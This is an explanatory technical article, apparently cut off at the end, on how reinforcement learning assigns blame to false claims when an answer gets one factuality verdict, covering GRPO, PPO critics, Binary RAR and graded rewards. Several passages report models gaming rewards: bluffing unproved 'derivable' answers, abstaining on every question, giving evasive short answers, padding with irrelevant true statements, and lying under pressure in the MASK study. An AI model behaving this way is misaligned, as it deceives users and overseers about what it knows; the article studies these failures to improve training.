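# How training assigns blame for a false claim when a whole answer gets one honesty verdict

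## One verdict on an answer of many claims

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a reward that comes at the end. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. For a large language model, the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it produces one at a time to build an answer. Developers often score only the finished answer. If they score it for truth, an answer with one wrong date can receive the same zero as an answer that is entirely wrong, and the score doesn't identify the date as the error.

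OpenAI's InstructGPT brought reinforcement learning to language models at scale in 2022, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. Many later systems dropped the critic, usually by using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt and applies the result equally to every token. Yang and colleagues call this uniform signal a central limitation of GRPO, though they report that methods without a critic match or beat PPO in practice and need far fewer computing resources.

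Meanwhile, answers have grown longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens for a school-level mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. The survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Its core methods all deal with reasoning or with agents that act over many turns, where one final result usually decides the reward. The claims in a factual answer, by contrast, need not build on one another, and each can be true or false by itself. The question of which claims are to blame therefore has a definite answer, which a reader could find with an encyclopedia.

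### An answer as a series of choices

To apply reinforcement learning to text, researchers treat the writing of an answer as a series of decisions. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set out the usual formulation. The state at any moment is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the next state, with no chance involved, and so all the randomness lies in the choice of token. The language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, is the policy, and one complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when the policy stops writing and the score for the whole answer arrives. (Training usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which has no bearing on which claim was false.)

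The value of a partly written answer, V(s), is the reward to expect if the policy finishes it. When the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the value is simply the probability of ending with a 1. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the reward to expect after the policy has added a particular token a to the text s. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

A token's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than what the policy would have written on average at the same point. Once a token is chosen, the resulting text is fixed, and no reward arrives before the end, so the token's advantage equals the value just after it minus the value just before it. For the last token, the score replaces the value after.

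These advantages enter the rule by which training changes the model, the policy gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, θ is its parameters, and the gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make token a_t more likely in that context. The advantage multiplies this gradient. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability. Training repeats this step over many sampled answers. Every method of credit assignment for truthful answers is a way of choosing the advantage for each token.

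Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) list six valid expressions for the multiplier in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, including the total reward of the whole sequence, Q and the advantage. The paper is about simulated walking robots, and PPO later adopted its method. If the quantities are exact and later rewards are not discounted, all six expressions give the same update on average, but with different amounts of noise. The advantage comes close to the least noise possible. However, nobody knows the true advantages of a real policy, so every algorithm has to estimate them.

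### The example

Suppose a user asks for a few lines about a bridge, and the model answers with four claims of 15 tokens each, 60 in total. They state who designed the bridge, which river it crosses, what year it opened and how long it is. The model gets these claims right with independent probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, respectively. A verifier, which is a model or procedure that checks an answer against evidence, returns 1 if all four claims are true and 0 otherwise. In the sampled answer, only the year is wrong. It takes up two tokens of the third claim, and the claim's other 13 tokens could appear unchanged in a true sentence.

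Before the first token, the value is the chance that all four claims will be true, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.487. Once the first claim has been written and is true, its factor drops out, leaving 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.513. After the second claim, the value is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The third claim gives a false year, so the value falls to 0 whatever the rest of the answer says.

| Point in the answer | Exact value | Change over the claim |
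|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.487 | |
| After claim 1, the designer (true) | 0.513 | +0.026 |
| After claim 2, the river (true) | 0.57 | +0.057 |
| After claim 3, the year (false) | 0 | −0.57 |
| After claim 4, the length (true) | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to −0.487, which is the verdict (0) minus the starting value. This holds for any answer, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) used this cancellation in *RUDDER*, a general method for delayed rewards. They spread the final reward along the sequence as differences between successive expected returns, and used the largest differences to find the actions responsible. They tested the method on artificial tasks and Atari games. In the bridge answer, the largest difference by far is the −0.57 at claim 3, so exact values would correctly put the blame on that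 claim.

The values would even show which token made the claim false. If the bridge opened in 1931 and the policy wrote 1913, with "19" as one token and "13" as the next, the value would stay above zero through "19" and fall to zero at "13".

A method with one signal for the whole answer subtracts the starting value from the verdict and applies the resulting −0.487 to all 60 tokens, 58 of which contain no error. The same happens outside factual writing, as in a database query described in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), where only the selected column is wrong. The training method combines several rewards into one shared advantage. Credit from the other rewards outweighs the penalty, so the whole query, including the wrong column, receives credit.

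The shared signal is still correct on average. When a rollout begins with the true designer, the verdict is 1 in 51.3% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the tokens of claim 1 receive +0.513 about half the time and −0.487 otherwise. The mean is +0.026, exactly the advantage in the table. But a single draw is about twenty times that size, and it takes about 380 rollouts with the same opening to shrink the noise in the average to 0.026. By comparison, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled each training question 64 times in all. The figure of 380 is only a rough guide, because what a network learns from one question also affects its answers to others, but it indicates that better credit assignment can teach the same lesson with fewer answers.

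Even with exact values, a second false claim in an answer receives no blame, because the verdict is all-or-nothing and the first false claim has already reduced the value to zero. With the probabilities above, about 8% of answers contain two or more false claims. If the score were instead the share of claims that are true, the value would start at 0.85, the false year would lower it by 0.15, and a later false claim would lower it again.

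The other property is that habitual errors receive small penalties, because an advantage measures departure from the policy's own average rather than how false a statement is. If the policy had written the right year only 5% of the time, the value before claim 3 would have been 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048. The false year would then have lowered the value by only 0.048, a twelfth of the penalty in the table for the same falsehood. Nearly all the learning would have to come from the rare rollout with the right year, which would receive an advantage of about +0.90.

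### Honesty and factual accuracy

The verdict in the example depends on whether the answer is true of the bridge, not on whether the model had the right year available and wrote another. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) drew the distinction that later work relies on. An AI system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. Truthfulness is tested against the world, and honesty against the system's beliefs. A system that makes a sincere mistake is therefore honest but not truthful, while one that asserts something it believes is false, and happens to be right, is truthful but not honest.

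Evans and colleagues recommended truthfulness as the standard for AI. It does not require settling what it means for a machine to believe something, and they thought a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest as well. They also warned that under a standard of honesty, a system that gains by asserting a falsehood has an incentive to come to believe it if an inspector checks only the system's beliefs. They called this strategic delusion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes read from a model's internals what it takes to be true, but that honesty still has no operational definition where they cannot.

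There is a good case for keeping honesty and accuracy apart, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements that support it. The researchers first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treated a consistent answer as its belief, and counted a lie when the earlier statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The exact rates deserve some caution because the models date from early 2025 and the automated scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a validation sample. The broad finding is still hard to dismiss, because a test of knowledge would have ranked the larger models as more honest. The paper adds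 that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty are in fact tests of knowledge.

Most experiments on training by verdict also measure accuracy, whatever word appears in the title. *TruthRL* (2025) defines its target in terms of correct answers, abstentions and factually incorrect responses. *BALTO* (2026) penalises individual words, which it selects by having an evaluator check the claims they belong to. Neither criterion depends on what the model believes. In the bridge example, a policy that knew the right year but wrote another gets the same verdict, 0, and the same change, −0.57, as a policy that guessed wrong in good faith.

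*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that the first of these can happen in training. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The reward was b for the answer "derivable", even without a valid proof. It was r for "underivable", but only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. If p is the chance that such a list passes, then on an underivable puzzle the honest answer has a higher average reward when pr is greater than b. No run with pr greater than b ended in a collapse of honesty. When pr was well below b, the models came to answer "derivable" on puzzles where this was false. On the simpler version of the task, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) fitted before training could still pick out the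 truth after the model's answers had stopped matching it.

The setting is artificial, since the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved answers, and the probe result comes from one task, but it still bears on what a penalty can teach. If the model already represents the right year, penalising the wrong one can push it towards the right one. Otherwise, the same penalty shifts probability to other years, most of them also wrong, or to wording that leaves the year out. The token has the same weight in the training update in both cases, and placing the penalty more precisely on the tokens that made the false claim does not distinguish them.

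### Inferring the false claim, or paying to find it

In the example, the values came from probabilities that were given. In real training, a developer can get information about which claim is false in two ways. The first is to infer it from the verdicts alone, by estimating how the chance of a good verdict changes as the answer goes on. PPO makes this estimate with its critic. A Monte Carlo value estimate instead finishes a partial answer several times and averages the results. The second way is to have a verifier check each claim, then convert the findings directly into token-level signals.

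The two kinds of feedback are usually called outcome supervision and process supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a theorem that seems to make process supervision unnecessary. Their procedure starts with sequences that have only total scores, fits a function that gives each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the totals, and then trains on the fitted rewards. They show that learning from totals needs no more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the sequence. They also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step-by-step rewards and still lead to the best policy, which formally supports using the changes in the table as a training signal.

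The theorem depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain each state and action that the trained policy will visit. This is a mild condition in a maze, because many routes lead through the same square. It is harder to meet in text, because a partly written answer contains every token before it, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing preference training for language models, that at the token level their condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially more demanding. For a 60-token answer, the theorem therefore gives little assurance that verdicts alone will reveal the false year within a practical number of samples. It does show that nothing in outcome feedback rules this out in principle, and success depends on how good the value estimates are. Zhang cautions that a critic's estimate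 is a prediction, and that it counts as evidence about what caused an outcome only after someone has calibrated it against actual continuations.

Direct checking had an early success in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models (networks that score answers) trained on labels for each step with ones trained on labels for the whole solution. The models trained on step labels were clearly better at picking a correct solution out of 500 candidates, at every training set size. The comparison tested selection, so it doesn't show how much a policy would gain from training on such scores.

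For factual answers, checking each claim separately would also remove the two oddities in the exact values. A verifier that marks each claim would penalise a second false claim as readily as the first, and a habitual falsehood as heavily as a rare one. The extra work may be modest, because a verifier that returns 1 only when all four claims are true already has to check all four in some way, but the answer would also have to be split into claims and each claim traced back to its tokens.

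It is harder to judge how much reliability is lost by scoring claims separately. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that in reasoning tasks, outcome rewards are sparse but hard to cheat when the verifier is sound, while step rewards usually come from learned models, which can be biased and which a policy can learn to exploit. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems in factual checks: uncertainty about which part of the text should get the credit, and uncertainty about whether the check itself is right. Faulty checks also affect verdicts on whole answers, and may affect them more. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an entirely true answer of four claims gets a verdict of 0 about 19% of the time, and a shared signal then penalises all 60 tokens. With claim-level signals, the same mistake would penalise only the 15 tokens of the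 misjudged claim.

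## Binary RAR, one factuality verdict shared by every token

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it does not single out the false claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) combined GRPO with the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no error anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. The trained models made far fewer false claims and mostly kept their other skills, even though each penalty for a false claim also fell on the true claims around it.

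### From eight verdicts to one number per token

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of n answers from the current policy, and the verifier gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

If four of eight answers about the bridge pass, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so passing answers get +1 and failing ones get −1. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's score. The answer with the wrong year gets −1 on all 60 tokens, including those that correctly name the designer and the river.

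The training step then computes a clipped term for each token t of each answer i:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big)$$

It adds up the terms of each answer, divides by the answer's length in tokens, and averages over the group. It then subtracts the penalty for drifting from the starting model (the KL divergence, with weight β) and adjusts the model to increase the result. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the answer, so it starts at 1. Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely, and one with a negative advantage gets none once it has become 20% less likely.

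When every answer in a group gets the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty acts on the group. In the bridge example, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Identical verdicts would be common for longer answers under a strict verdict. With 30 independent claims, each true with probability 0.9, only 4% of answers would pass, and about 71% of groups would contain no passing answer.

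### The penalty on true claims

Giving −1 to a correct designer is a mistake within a single answer, but the answers that pass compensate for it. Before division by the standard deviation, the tokens that name the right designer still receive +0.026 on average, as calculated earlier, while those of a wrong year receive −0.487. In a real group both numbers are slightly closer to zero, because the group's mean includes the answer's own reward. Bottman and Oblomkov show that this multiplies the average by (n−1)/n, which turns +0.026 into about +0.022 in a group of eight.

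The drawback is noise. A single verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average over N answers has a standard error of 0.5/√N. With the 380 answers mentioned earlier, the signal is only as large as one standard error, and it takes about 1,500 answers for the signal to reach two.

This calculation treats each answer as an independent draw, which is too pessimistic for text that the answers in a group share. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all eight answers open with the same 15 tokens, the positive and negative advantages on those tokens cancel. The probability of naming the right designer changes only in groups where some answers name a wrong one. Those answers have all failed, so the group's net push is either towards the right designer or zero. If the designer is a choice between right and wrong, the average push equals one standard error after about three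 groups of eight.

The figure of 380 better describes wording that appears in only one answer of a group. If that answer fails because of the year, no passing answer contains the same wording to offset the −1. Sampled answers usually diverge after a few words, so most tokens in a long answer are probably closer to this case. So the shared signal handles the choice between a true and a false fact reasonably well, but it also makes harmless phrasings more or less likely at random.

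Some of GRPO's normalisations break the exact argument. Dividing by the standard deviation does the least damage when the verdict is binary. On any one prompt, it multiplies all the average signals by the same factor, so the right designer gets about +0.048 and the wrong year −0.90, in the same proportion as before. But the factor differs between prompts. If only one answer in eight passes, that answer gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes get more weight than their rewards alone would give them.

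Dividing by the length of the answer causes more trouble. A token in a failing 120-token answer receives half the penalty of a token in a failing 60-token answer, so the credit for a claim depends on how much text surrounds it. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, but in later updates it removes the gradient for tokens whose probabilities have already moved far enough. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. With a single update per batch, the argument still holds for Dr. GRPO, apart from the factor (n−1)/n and the KL penalty.

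### The retrieval check and its results

Chen, Asai and colleagues built the training set from real user prompts whose answers contain checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched the web using a reference answer and saved up to ten pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages for each new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against these passages for contradictions, which made training two to four times faster than checking claim by claim.

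They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and compared binary RAR with several alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning imitated the most factual of eight sampled answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained on pairs of a more and a less factual answer. Of two other reinforcement learning runs, one used a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, and the other used VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that web evidence supports. The table gives the percentage of false claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, where the model could reply "I don't know".

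| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 4B, long | 4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Binary RAR has the lowest error rate in every column. It beats VeriScore by only 3.1 points on long answers from the 8B model, but its lead is much larger on short questions, where an answer usually makes one claim, so there is little blame to divide among claims.

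The long answers improved mainly because the model made fewer claims. On a test that asks for biographies, the 8B model went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims it dropped were false, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared penalty suppresses true and false claims alike.

The 8B model kept its other skills after training with Binary RAR. Its average over ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. Training with VeriScore lowered the average to 59.6, mostly because of AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of answers. The AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with Binary RAR. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to decide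 when to stop training, stopping when any of them had fallen by more than 10%. Even with this rule, the VeriScore model ended 22.8% down on AlpacaEval.

A second group, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), obtained much smaller gains in *Only Say What You Know*, where they trained models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. With Binary RAR, it went from 60.6 to 59.7 on Qwen3-4B, from 65.6 to 65.8 on Qwen3-8B and from 67.5 to 68.5 on Qwen3-14B. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved substantially, from 61.5 to 68.1. VeriScore came within 0.7 points of Binary RAR on all four models. A model that drops false claims and keeps true ones should also do better on this score, so the choice of metric does not explain the disagreement. Differences in prompts or in how the two groups checked claims might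 explain it. So far, the evidence for large reductions on the Qwen models comes from one group.

### A graded reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also trained with a shared GRPO signal, but scored answers by degree. VeriScore supplies two counts for each answer, the number of claims T and the number with support F. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + w_d \log(1+F) + w_r \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

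The terms measure precision, detail and relevance. For relevance, a language model compares the answer being scored with one from a reference model and adds the weight w_r if the answer being scored is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

With the precision term alone, the bridge answer scores 0.8 if all four claims are true, 0.6 if only the year is wrong, and 0.4 if two claims are wrong. A second error therefore lowers the score further, which it doesn't do under a binary verdict. The right designer's average credit is only 0.01, but the standard deviation is also lower, at about 0.12, so the average reaches one standard error after about 150 answers instead of 380. The binary verdict is steadier for the wrong year, because it is always 0 while the graded score still varies with the other three claims.

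Leaving out the doubtful year raises the chance of a binary pass from 0.487 to 0.812, but it raises the average precision term only from 0.68 to 0.70, which is a much weaker reason to omit it. Adding a claim that might be wrong can never raise the chance of a binary pass, so the binary verdict never rewards added detail. The precision term rises on average when the added claim has more than a 70% chance of being right.

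Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most factual answers, then applied Dr. GRPO with four answers per prompt. On average over six benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 54.4% of comparisons. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons, so GRPO's advantage over DPO was mainly in answer quality. No human raters checked these results, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can adapt to the quirks of an automatic checker.

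Their ablation shows what happens when parts of the reward are missing.

| Reward (weights) | Precision, % | Supported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (0.01 and 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (0.1 and 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

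Precision was highest when the answers were worst. Without a relevance term, the model learned to add correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to talk about immigration law instead, and then made many true statements about it. The main model's answers gained detail even though its detail weight was zero. The precision formula may partly explain this, because it adds 1 to the denominator, so one true claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91.

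Binary RAR has the opposite weakness. In an ablation with a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. In other ablations by Chen, Asai and colleagues, general quality still fell when VeriScore was turned into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5, and when their own verifier rated answers from 0 to 10. The benefit apparently came from combining a binary score with a check of the whole answer. This is a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw, since they argue that partial credit is what makes VeriScore easy to exploit.

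Their description of the VeriScore baseline also mentions no relevance term. The fall on AlpacaEval therefore resembles the 43.5% win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found when they rewarded precision alone, a problem they largely fixed. Nobody has yet compared Binary RAR with their complete reward on the same model.

### When a verdict leads to abstention or bluffing

A reply of "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so Binary RAR gives it the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. After training, the 8B model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about subjects that are often obscure. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to always give an answer, even a guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased the facts.

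An ordinary correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose Reinforced Hesitation, which changes the reward for a wrong answer to −λ. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which exceeds the 0 for abstaining when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Answering is therefore better than abstaining above 50% confidence when λ is 1, and above about 91% when λ is 10.

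Qwen3-1.7B was trained on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, and the model abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it was abstaining on every puzzle by the end. On competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

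Bottman and Oblomkov explain such collapses with a comparison inside the GRPO group. Suppose one kind of answer always pays b, while an attempt pays r with probability p. If k of the n answers take the sure payment, the average advantages without division by the standard deviation are

$$A_{\text{sure}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Whichever option has the higher average reward gains in every group that contains both. If λ is added to every Reinforced Hesitation reward, abstaining always receives λ and a right answer receives 1 + λ, and the threshold stays the same.

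They tested this on school mathematics with a small model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on at most 3% of problems. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty 25% above the critical value should also have led to collapse, but the model still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy had risen enough during training to make answering worthwhile.

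Binary RAR gives correct answers and abstentions the same reward of 1, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever p, the chance that an attempted answer is correct, is below 1. If training could adjust every possible answer to a question separately, it would suppress the wrong ones, and the KL penalty would preserve the starting model's ratio of correct answers to abstentions. But a model can't separate right answers from wrong ones for facts it hasn't learned, so it can only learn to attempt an answer less often. The selective abstention on PopQA therefore depended on the KL penalty, on stopping training in time, and on how well the model could distinguish the questions it was likely to get wrong.

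A single penalty for a whole answer can also discourage reliable claims. The bridge answer is entirely true with probability 0.487, so under Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 1 the model would do better to say nothing, and three claims that are each at least 90% reliable would be lost along with the year. Without the year, the answer is fully correct 81% of the time and is worth giving as long as the penalty is below about 4.3. The shorter answer earns a higher expected reward, but the policy has to find it by sampling answers that happen to omit the year, because the verdict doesn't identify the year as the problem.

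Bluffing results when the guaranteed reward goes to an unchecked substantive claim. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the model could earn b by asserting that a conclusion followed, without a valid proof. Just below the threshold, at pr = 0.95b, honesty fell in all four runs with a working checker but ended at 68% to 85%, because the checker rewarded valid attempts and the model got better at producing them. In four control runs that rewarded attempts at random, with the same starting average, honesty ended at 1% or less. Dividing by the standard deviation would also move the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that honesty would then survive in one of their models whenever r exceeded b, but they did not train a model that way.

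Binary RAR can reward a similar bluff. Its verifier checks only for contradictions, so an invented opening year for an obscure bridge gets a 1 if none of the retrieved passages gives the date. An admission of ignorance also gets a 1, so the reward does not favour it over the invention. VeriScore counts unsupported claims against the answer, which penalises such inventions but also true claims that the search fails to confirm.

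## The PPO critic read as a claim-by-claim signal

PPO can give every token its own advantage because its critic predicts the final score again after each token. If the prediction dropped when the policy wrote a false year, the drop would locate the false claim without a separate check of each claim. In experiments on mathematics, critics have scored finished answers well but have usually failed to identify where an answer went wrong.

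### Training the critic

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains in a loop. When the policy is a language model, it writes a batch of answers, the verifier scores each one, and the critic predicts a value at every position. PPO uses the scores and predictions to compute advantages, then updates both networks several times before sampling a new batch. The policy's update uses the same clipped term as GRPO, but with a separate advantage for each token. Clipping makes it safe to reuse a batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

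The critic often starts as a copy of the policy, with an output layer that produces one number instead of a probability for each possible token. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and a target. In the simplest setting, the target at every position is the verdict R:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

For the bridge answer, all 60 targets are 0, including those within the true claim about the designer. This does no harm on average, because other answers with the same opening pass and have targets of 1. The prediction with the smallest average error for an opening is the share of its continuations that pass, which is the opening's value. But a long opening rarely occurs twice in training, so the critic has to estimate its value from what it learned on other texts.

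### From predictions to advantages

The temporal-difference error measures how much the critic's prediction changes over one token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, where the error is the verdict minus the critic's final prediction. If the critic were exact, each token's error would equal its advantage.

Real critics are not exact. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues set out in their 2015 paper on walking robots, therefore also counts the errors at later tokens:

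$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights shrink. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but the language-model experiments below use no discount. With λ = 0, a token's advantage is its own error. With λ = 1, the predictions after the token cancel, leaving the verdict minus the prediction just before the token, R − V(s_t).

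A setting of 1 relies least on the critic, so the average update is correct even if the critic's predictions are poor, although single updates are noisy. Lower settings reduce the noise but bias the update whenever the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

### A flat critic and an exact one

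Suppose the bridge answer names the designer at token 10, the river at token 25, the false year at token 40 and the length at token 55. A flat critic, which cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, predicts 0.487 at every token, because the average verdict for this question is the best constant prediction. An exact critic predicts the values calculated earlier. The table shows the advantage each critic gives to five tokens.

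| Token | Flat, λ = 1 | Flat, λ = 0.95 | Flat, λ = 0 | Exact, λ = 1 | Exact, λ = 0.95 | Exact, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, designer (true) | −0.487 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.487 | −0.07 | +0.026 |
| 25, river (true) | −0.487 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.513 | −0.21 | +0.057 |
| 40, year (false) | −0.487 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 55, length (true) | −0.487 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, last token | −0.487 | −0.487 | −0.487 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

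The flat critic predicts 0.487 at every token, so its only error comes at the end, when the verdict is 0. With λ = 1, all 60 tokens receive this full error, which is the same uniform signal that GRPO gives before dividing by the standard deviation. With λ = 0, only the last token gets a penalty, and that token may be just a full stop.

With λ = 0.95, the false year, 20 tokens from the end, gets −0.487 × 0.95²⁰, or about −0.17. Each token of the true claim about the length gets between −0.24 and −0.487. The penalty depends only on how close a token is to the end, so in a longer answer most of the text would receive almost no penalty. A false claim 500 tokens before the end would have a weight of about 7 in a trillion.

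The same shrinkage affects the critic's own training when λ is below 1. The critic's training target is the advantage plus its old prediction. For the first token of the bridge answer, the target is 0.463, so a verdict of 0 would hardly lower the prediction. For this reason, one method described in the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) uses a λ of 1 for the critic while keeping it at 0.95 for the policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project that trained models to reason, used a λ of 1 in its PPO training.

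The exact critic places the blame perfectly with λ = 0 but not with λ = 1. With λ = 1, it spares everything after the false year, but the claims about the designer and the river still receive advantages of −0.487 and −0.513. Other rollouts, in which the year is right, offset these penalties only on average. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the useful information at λ = 1 is the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages, which equals the change in the critic's prediction.

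A critic can locate a false claim only if it can detect the error from the text so far. To mark 1913 as wrong, its network must either already represent the right year or have learned from earlier verdicts that answers with 1913 fail. It can learn this when training samples the question many times, since answers with the wrong year always fail and those with the right year pass 81% of the time. For an obscure fact that comes up only once, the critic would need to represent the fact already, and a critic that starts as a copy of the policy probably has the same gaps.

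The critic also misplaces blame if its prediction drops too late. Suppose the prediction stays high at "1913" and falls only when a later, true sentence mentions an event that doesn't fit the date. With λ = 0, training would then penalize the true sentence.

### The critic's value as a measure of confidence

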